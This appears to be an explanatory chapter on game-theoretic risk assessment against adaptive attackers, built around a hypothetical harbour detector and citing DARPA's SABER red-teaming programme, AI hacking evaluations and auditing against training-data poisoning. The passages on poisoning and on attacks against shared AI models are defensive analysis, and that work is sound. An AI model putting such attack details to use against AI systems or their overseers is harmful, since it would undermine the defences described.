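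The researchers compared five strategies for placing the guards in seven versions of the game, each with different payoffs, and had 40 players respond to each strategy in each version. The strategy based on quantal response gave the defender a higher average payoff than the one that assumed perfect rationality in all seven versions, and the difference was statistically significant in five. It also beat a strategy based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains and losses, in every version.

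Taylor and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which players tried to take gold that pirates were guarding. The researchers varied how much of the pirates' defence the players could observe. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniformly random ones in every condition, including when the players could observe nothing.

These results are more direct evidence that a better model of the attacker improves the defence, at least against players like these. They don't establish that the forecasts are accurate, because a strategy can win if its model of the attacker is less wrong than its rival's. Unlike these players, real attackers may take months to plan, have much more at stake and have to work out the guards' probabilities themselves.

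Planning for errors would help less against an attacker who makes fewer of them than the players did. In a game of pure conflict, no strategy beats minimax against a perfectly rational attacker. An and colleagues used the Boston payoffs to simulate attackers with different levels of precision (λ), and PROTECT's strategy did better than minimax throughout the range they considered realistic. But all the simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula, so the simulation did not test the formula itself.

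PROTECT's advantage grew when patrols deviated from the plan. A minimax strategy usually leaves several targets equally exposed, so a random error is likely to weaken protection at one of them. PROTECT's strategy typically has only one weakest target, so an error is less likely to affect that target. A defender whose crews often get called away may have another reason to prefer PROTECT.

### Why attack records mislead

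A successful defence discourages some attackers, who leave no record. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the defence, which Taylor and colleagues say is generally impossible.

Deterrence can also distort the records of attacks that do happen. Suppose ten amateur and five professional crews try to enter the harbour each year, and the operators then install a visibly better detector that halves the miss rate for both groups. The amateurs decide it is no longer worth trying.

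| | Amateurs | Professionals | Boats missed | Recorded miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 10 attempts, 10% missed | 5 attempts, 40% missed | 3 | 20% |
| New detector | No attempts | 5 attempts, 20% missed | 1 | 20% |

The recorded miss rate is the same in both years, although the new detector is twice as good and lets in only a third as many boats. An analyst who looked only at that rate would conclude that the money was wasted.

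Arrest counts are just as ambiguous. The Los Angeles police reported more arrests, and crews in Boston reported illicit activity in a port where none had been documented before. Researchers treated both as signs of success. If the numbers had fallen, they could have said the system was deterring crime. Defenders should therefore decide in advance what result would count against the new system.

Switching a system on and off on different days and comparing the results would avoid some of these problems, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The harbour's operators already do something similar, because they draw the detector's setting at random each night. If the draw is secret, intruders should use disguise equally often on camera-led and radar-led nights, so a clear difference would suggest that someone is leaking the setting. If there is no leak,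 the log also allows a fair comparison of the two settings against the current mix of attacks. It doesn't show how intruders would respond if the operators changed the probability of drawing each setting.

### Attackers who wait for a better target

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that little can be learned from past cyberattacks about an attack that could destabilize the whole financial system. So far, most attackers have been criminals who chose less important targets, and the financial system absorbed the damage. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attack on one model shared by many AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions. Such an attack would be harder and more likely to provoke retaliation, so it becomes worthwhile only when enough agents depend on the model.

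For example, suppose an attack on one agent earns 1 and costs 0.5, while an attack on the shared model earns 1 for every agent that uses it and costs 20. A profit-seeking attacker will target a single agent when there are 15 agents, but the shared model when there are 25. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a long record of attacks from when there were 15 agents would not help to predict attacks once there are 25.

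The argument also covers attackers who care little about profit, such as a state that wants to cause disruption. They may find the shared model attractive even when criminals do not. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the risk from each attacker type's best attack and take the highest, so the estimate depends on which types the analyst includes. Adding one very capable type can raise the estimate, however unlikely that type is.

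Nagaraj and Lee's reasoning is sound as a warning against extrapolating from minor attacks, but it makes their model hard to test. A decade without a major attack would be equally consistent with a serious threat that has not yet materialized and with no serious threat. They describe all of their numerical parameters as illustrative, so the model does not provide a measured risk.

### Testing military AI in the field

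For military AI, even the chance that an attempted attack succeeds is mostly unmeasured. DARPA's *SABER*, a summary of the agency's red-teaming programme, states that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Most attacks have been demonstrated in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could examine the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that these attacks may not work as well in real operations.

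Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that there was no real way to quantify the risks. He also said researchers had focused too much on the model and too little on the rest of the attack surface.

SABER is a 24-month programme that tests autonomous vehicles expected to enter service within one to three years. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months on exercises with ground vehicles and then repeats the process with drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise lasts at least seven days, and the red team receives different levels of access to the target so that the organisers can measure how much inside knowledge helps. They also record the computing resources the red team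 uses and whether it degrades the human supervisor's decisions.

If the exercises succeed, they could fill in a table like the harbour's with rough estimates of the loss from each attack. Like the harbour's trials, they would not measure how often a real enemy would choose each attack.

Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February 2026 that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the programme and might award more (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*). Outsiders may see few of the results because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish.

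### How long an estimate lasts

Even a well-tested estimate becomes outdated as attackers' costs and skills change. Suppose the cost of disguising a boat halves every year because of new design software. The operators originally believed that this cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.30, and they keep the detector camera-led on 52% of nights.

| Years since the estimate | Range of costs | Share using disguise | Miss rate |
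|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.30 | 21% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 43% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.075 | 86% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.0375 | 100% | 30.8% |

After one year, the strategy is no better than minimax, and after that it is worse. The minimax bound stays at 27.1% because it does not depend on how much a disguise costs the intruder. The bound would become outdated if the software also made disguises more convincing, which would change the miss rates, or if it made a new kind of attack possible.

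The operators would be slow to detect the change from the harbour's log. Suppose they review the estimate whenever at least five of the year's ten intruders use disguise. If the share is still 21%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 4% of years. If the share has risen to 43%, the rule triggers a review in only 44% of years. Watching the price and quality of disguises would probably give them an earlier warning.

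AI tools can change several inputs at once. Nagaraj and Lee cite demonstrations in which AI agents found and exploited software vulnerabilities by themselves, and they expect attackers to use such agents to study and attack many targets cheaply. Evaluations of AI models' hacking ability, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, can help analysts update the cost of an attack, its chance of success and the list of attacks an unskilled person can attempt. These evaluations do not measure what attackers want or how many there are.

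Some defences also last longer than others. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the defender has to keep improving detection as attackers improve, whereas completely removing a dangerous capability works against attackers of any skill. For example, if the harbour has a second entrance that nobody needs, the operators could wall it off to stop every boat, however well disguised. If they installed a detector there instead, they would need to test its miss rate regularly as disguises improved.

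The operators should therefore record the date of each estimate and the conditions under which it holds, such as the detector's version and the equipment intruders can buy. A new jammer on the market would be a reason to repeat the trials immediately, even if the estimate were only a month old.

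## Using game results in a safety assessment

The harbour authority wants to know how likely an intruder is to get in. This depends on more than the detector's miss rate, because a watch officer also guards the entrance and an intrusion succeeds only if both fail to notice the boat. Engineers use event trees to analyse safeguards in combination, and a game can form part of an event tree.

### A game inside an event tree

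The analyst builds the tree as usual but treats the attacker's decisions differently. Chance events keep the probabilities from records, and safeguards keep the probabilities from tests. At each of the attacker's decisions, the analyst enters no probability and instead solves for the choice that does the most damage. (The disputed bioterrorism assessment used experts' probabilities at these points.) For the harbour, the steps are:

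1. Fog covers the harbour on one night in five, according to weather records.
2. The operators draw the detector's setting, which is camera-led with probability p.
3. The intruder, who knows p but not the result of the draw, chooses disguise or jamming.
4. The detector misses the boat at the rate measured in the trials.
5. The officer misses 20% of the remaining boats in fog and 5% on a clear night.

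We assume that fog does not affect the detector's four miss rates. If the intruder comes on a random night, the officer misses 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% of the boats that get past the detector. This rate is the same for disguise and jamming, so the operators' best strategy is still to be camera-led with probability 3/7. The conditional risk for the whole system is 27.1% × 8% = 2.2%.

If an intruder can wait for fog, the first step becomes the intruder's decision. The officer then misses 20% of the remaining boats, and the conditional risk rises to 5.4%.

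In a larger tree, the analyst also has to record what the attacker knows at each decision. An intruder who can see from the water that the officer has left his post will choose differently from one who can't.

### Attacks that weaken both safeguards

So far, the officer's miss rate has been the same for both attacks. But a disguise that fools a camera may also fool a person. Suppose that in fog the officer misses half of the disguised boats that get past the detector, and still only one in five of the boats with jammers. The chances that both safeguards fail are then

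| | Disguise | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera-led** | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 |
| **Radar-led** | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 |

The operators should again make the two attacks equally good for the intruder:

0.05 + 0.20p = 0.08 − 0.06p, so p = 3/26.

They should therefore be camera-led on only about 12% of nights, which gives a conditional risk of 7.3%. If they kept the old strategy of being camera-led on 3/7 of nights, intruders would use disguise and succeed 13.6% of the time.

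| What the intruder can do | Camera-led | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the detector on a random night | 43% | 2.2% |
| Fool the detector and wait for fog | 43% | 5.4% |
| Fool both and wait for fog, with the old strategy | 43% | 13.6% |
| Fool both and wait for fog, with the new strategy | 12% | 7.3% |

An analyst who solved the detector's game without the officer, then multiplied the result by the officer's usual miss rate in fog, would report 5.4% and recommend the wrong strategy. The officer is already good at stopping some attacks, so the detector should concentrate on the ones he is bad at stopping. The test team can find these only by sending disguised boats past the officer as well as the detector.

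### Acceptance rules that need a frequency

Someone must then decide whether 7.3% is acceptable. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, assessors give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, then use a matrix to find its risk level. According to slides from the defence industry association NDIA that reproduce the matrix, a hazard of "Critical" severity, the second-highest category, is a High risk if it is Frequent or Probable, Serious if Occasional, and Medium if Remote or Improbable.

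Suppose the harbour authority adopts this matrix, classes an undetected intrusion as Critical, and expects the detector to serve for ten years.

| Average rate of attempts | Chance of a successful intrusion in ten years | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | Over 99% | Frequent | High |
| One a century | 0.7% | Occasional | Serious |
| One in a thousand years | 0.07% | Remote | Medium |

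The conditional risk is 7.3% in every row, so the rating depends on the number of attempts, which the game does not provide. NDIA describes the probability of an Improbable hazard as generally less than one in a million. To justify that rating, the authority would need evidence that the chance of even one attempt in ten years is below about 1 in 73,000, and no harbour log could provide it.

Where frequency data are missing, the standard lets assessors choose a probability level from its verbal description, but an assessor who picks "Remote" is still judging how often people will attack. The numerical limits are also partly a convention. According to a 2005 NDIA presentation, a committee set them, and the one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions and seemed "unapproachable".

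The standard already makes an exception for software. A passage quoted by the software-testing company LDRA states that assessors cannot rely solely on severity and probability, because historical data cannot show how likely a single software function is to fail. Instead, they use severity and the software's degree of control over the system to set what Whitford's tutorial calls the *level of rigor*, meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and check the software. A similar rule for attacks could require more testing where the harm is severe and the AI component acts without a human check. However, the authority would still not know how much risk remains, because the rule would only determine how much work the engineers do.

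The matrix could change if the standard is revised. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* lists the September 2023 version as current. But DeLuca's 2024 slides report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision would follow if the responsible bodies approved it.

### Rating the attacker instead

Security engineers often avoid the missing frequency by describing how difficult an attack is or who could carry it out.

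ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, uses *attack feasibility ratings*. One of its methods bases the rating on the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the target, and how long he has access to it. The analyst rates feasibility from very low to high and combines the rating with the attack's impact to get a risk value. In the harbour, jamming would probably get a higher rating than disguise because it takes little preparation.

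Such ratings are useful for sorting a long list of possible attacks, but an attack's feasibility is a poor guide to how often it will happen, because attackers may ignore an easy attack and attempt a difficult one that they think is worth the effort. Rating each attack separately also leaves out how attackers switch between them. For example, the rating for disguise would stay the same even if the operators made the detector permanently camera-led.

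IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four *security levels* by the kind of attacker each is meant to resist. Level 1 is for casual or accidental violations. Level 2 is for deliberate attackers with simple means and few resources, and level 4 is for highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. A buyer can choose a level without estimating how many such attackers there are.

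The buyer gets no measure of the remaining loss. For each level, the standards set requirements for matters such as user authentication, data integrity and network separation. A harbour system could meet all of them and still miss 27% of disguised boats, because an intruder can disguise a boat with a tarpaulin without logging in to the system.

Nuclear security uses a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and possible help from insiders. In the United States, regulators test the defences of nuclear power plants with mock assaults. This approach is the closest of the three to a game model because it specifies what the attacker can do and then tests whether the defence would hold.

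A conditional risk fits this kind of rule well because nobody needs to estimate the number of attempts. For example, the harbour authority could define its threat as a crew with one boat, one item of equipment and no inside help, and require that no such crew succeed in more than 10% of attempts. The new strategy would pass at 7.3%, and the old one would fail at 13.6%.

The rule gives no protection against attackers who fall outside the description, and no estimate of how common they are. Operators of US nuclear plants do not have to defend against an enemy state, because the government takes responsibility for that. A harbour authority may have nobody to take on that responsibility. Officials may also take into account what operators can afford when they write the description, in which case meeting it shows less than it appears to. Many governments keep the details secret for good reasons,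 so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

### What current rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, which check whether a system with AI components works in realistic use, and live fire tests, which check, among other things, whether it survives attack. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as an image detector usually does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, even though some of the clearest evidence of how AI systems fail against a determined opponent comes from this type of system.

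Live fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion and extraction, and must consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors. Test plans must allow for new evaluations as threats change. Testers must also assess whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected system behaviour, so in the harbour example they would test the officer as well as the detector.

The manual requires assessors to quantify risks "where possible", but none of its procedures calls for a game model. The tests it requires could supply the values in a payoff table. Its reserved test data, which developers never see, are a good safeguard against a model that has merely learned the test. They are less useful against an opponent who looks for cases the data omit, though the manual allows for the data to grow over time.

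The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for test teams working with engineers who are still building a system. It acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers early and adding *formal methods*, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. Its section headings cover simulation, formal methods and visibility into models, but not game theory.

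Later releases of the guidebook are meant to cover generative AI and to give more detail on reinforcement learning and risk management. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the US military's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists the February 2025 release.

A newer rule, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), covers cyber testing in general. According to AFACPO's *MPM Update*, the process it describes includes threat assessments, a description of the attack surface and an assessment of how cyberattacks could affect the mission. An analyst could use this material to decide who the attacker in a game is and what he can do.

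Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The Article does not require a game model or any other particular method of estimating the risk.

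"Appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. A provider could show that its detector resists a few published attacks and call that appropriate, or it could report the loss from the best attack within a stated class. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, so the provider could report a conditional risk in those instructions.

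### Two newer approaches

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives a way to estimate expected yearly damage, which game results usually don't include. It covers harm that people cause with the help of general-purpose AI, such as cyberattacks, whereas the harbour faces attacks on an AI component. The basic calculation would still apply. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

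Experts first estimate these quantities without AI assistance, and then for AI models of increasing ability. For each estimate they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss and revise their answers, and a computer combines the results by random sampling. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To check the review process, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they gave to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that the expert was paying attention and would catch an obvious error, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

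This method reflects how attackers adapt only as far as the experts take it into account. The experts consider whether better AI would attract more attackers or help them get past existing defences, but none of the six steps solves for the attacker's best response to a change in defences. The paper also notes that its model does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, though a higher chance of success might attract more attempts.

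One proposed use of the method is to decide where to spend money on defence, which requires estimating how attackers will respond to a safeguard. Suppose the harbour's improved strategy cuts intruders' success rate from 13.6% to 7.3%. With ten attempts a year in both cases, it would prevent about 0.6 successful intrusions a year. If the lower success rate also discouraged intruders, so that only four tried each year, it would prevent about 1.1, and a model that assumed a fixed number of attempts would understate the benefit. A model with fixed routes will overstate the benefit if attackers respond to a stronger safeguard by finding a route around it.

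In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games, which account for how an attacker will respond, to decide how to audit AI systems when reviewers cannot check everything. In one application, an attacker chooses which training data to corrupt, and the defender commits to a random pattern of checks. They cite research in which around 250 poisoned examples were enough to affect a model, even when the rest of the data set was very large. Checking a small random sample would probably miss so few poisoned examples.

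Suppose the harbour buys training images from two suppliers and can check only one delivery a month. An attacker can corrupt one of the two deliveries, and checking the corrupted delivery always reveals the corruption. Undetected corruption causes a loss of 3 units if it is in the main supplier's delivery and 1 unit if it is in the minor supplier's. If the operators always check the main supplier, the attacker corrupts the other delivery and the operators lose 1 unit. If they choose by coin toss, the attacker corrupts the main supplier's delivery and the operators lose 1.5 units on average. Checking the main supplier at random three times in four limits the average loss to 0.75 units, whichever delivery the attacker corrupts.

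Kim and colleagues also apply the idea to testing before release. An auditor must divide reviewers among subjects such as coding, medicine and law, knowing that an attacker may exploit the areas that get the least attention. The attacker is unlikely to know the whole audit plan, but Kim and colleagues argue that it is cautious to assume he does, because people can often learn which samples or contributors are rechecked.

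The proposal contains no experiments and lists payoff estimation as an open problem. In the example above, someone would have to know that corrupting the main supplier's images does three times as much damage. Kim and colleagues cite the use of security games at Los Angeles airport and by the US Coast Guard as a proven record, but the evidence from both mostly supports random schedules in general.

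The two approaches could be combined, with experts estimating the number of attempts and a game used to estimate the share that succeed. If experts expected between 2 and 20 attempts a year, a conditional risk of 7.3% would imply between 0.15 and 1.5 successful intrusions a year. The experts would need a new estimate for each defence, because a stronger one might deter intruders.

### What a report should state

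A reader can judge a figure such as 7.3% only by knowing what went into it. For the harbour, a defensible report would state at least the following:

| Item | Harbour example |
|---|---|
| Attacker class | A crew with one boat and one item of equipment that anyone can buy, without inside help |
| Strategy set | Disguise or jamming, on a night the crew chooses |
| Source of payoffs | Staged trials of the detector and the officer; every undetected intrusion counts as 1; no assumptions about the crew's aims |
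| Solution concept | Minimax, with the operators camera-led on 12% of nights and the nightly draw kept secret |
| Range of results | 7.3% of attempts succeed at most; 8.8% if the officer misses 60% of disguised boats instead of 50% |
| Date of expiry | One year after the trials, or earlier if engineers retrain the detector or a new jammer comes on sale |

The report should also state that it gives no yearly frequency and why. Otherwise someone may copy 7.3% into a box marked "probability".

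The definition of the attacker class deserves the most scrutiny, because a small change in its wording can change the result a lot. The harbour's red team found that disguise and jamming together get past the detector 60% to 70% of the time. If the officer still misses half of the disguised boats, a crew with both would succeed in about 34% of attempts against the 12% strategy. The table excludes that crew by allowing only one item of equipment. This may be reasonable if jammers are rare and bulky, but since the operators know about the attack, the report must give the reason for excluding it and put the 34% next to the 7.3%.

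The assessment also needs to explain the solution concept in plain words, because a reader who does not know what "minimax" means cannot tell whether 7.3% is a bound or a forecast.

### Whether to give a number at all

A common objection is that any such number invites false confidence. Readers remember "7.3%" and forget the conditions, and the decimal point suggests a precision that 100 trial runs cannot provide. Once the number is in a summary or a contract, people may never look at the table again. Saying that "the risk from deliberate intrusion is uncertain" at least does not mislead anyone.

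But the authority still has to decide what to do. Suppose a patrol boat would cost €50,000 a year and stop every intrusion, and that each undetected intrusion costs €100,000. If the authority compares average costs and decides against the boat, it is assuming fewer than one successful intrusion every two years, or fewer than seven attempts a year if 7.3% succeed. The decision depends on this assumption even if the report leaves the number out, but the omission makes it harder for anyone to point out that the log shows ten attempts.

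*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numerical predictions make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and damage does not rise at all, its makers know they have something to correct. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

These are good reasons to give a number, but they do not justify false precision. The harbour authority might do better to report "roughly 7% to 9% for a crew with one method, and about a third for a crew with both". It could also report how many attempts a year would change its decision, which here is seven. People who disagree about how many intruders there are can then at least agree on whether the difference would change the decision.
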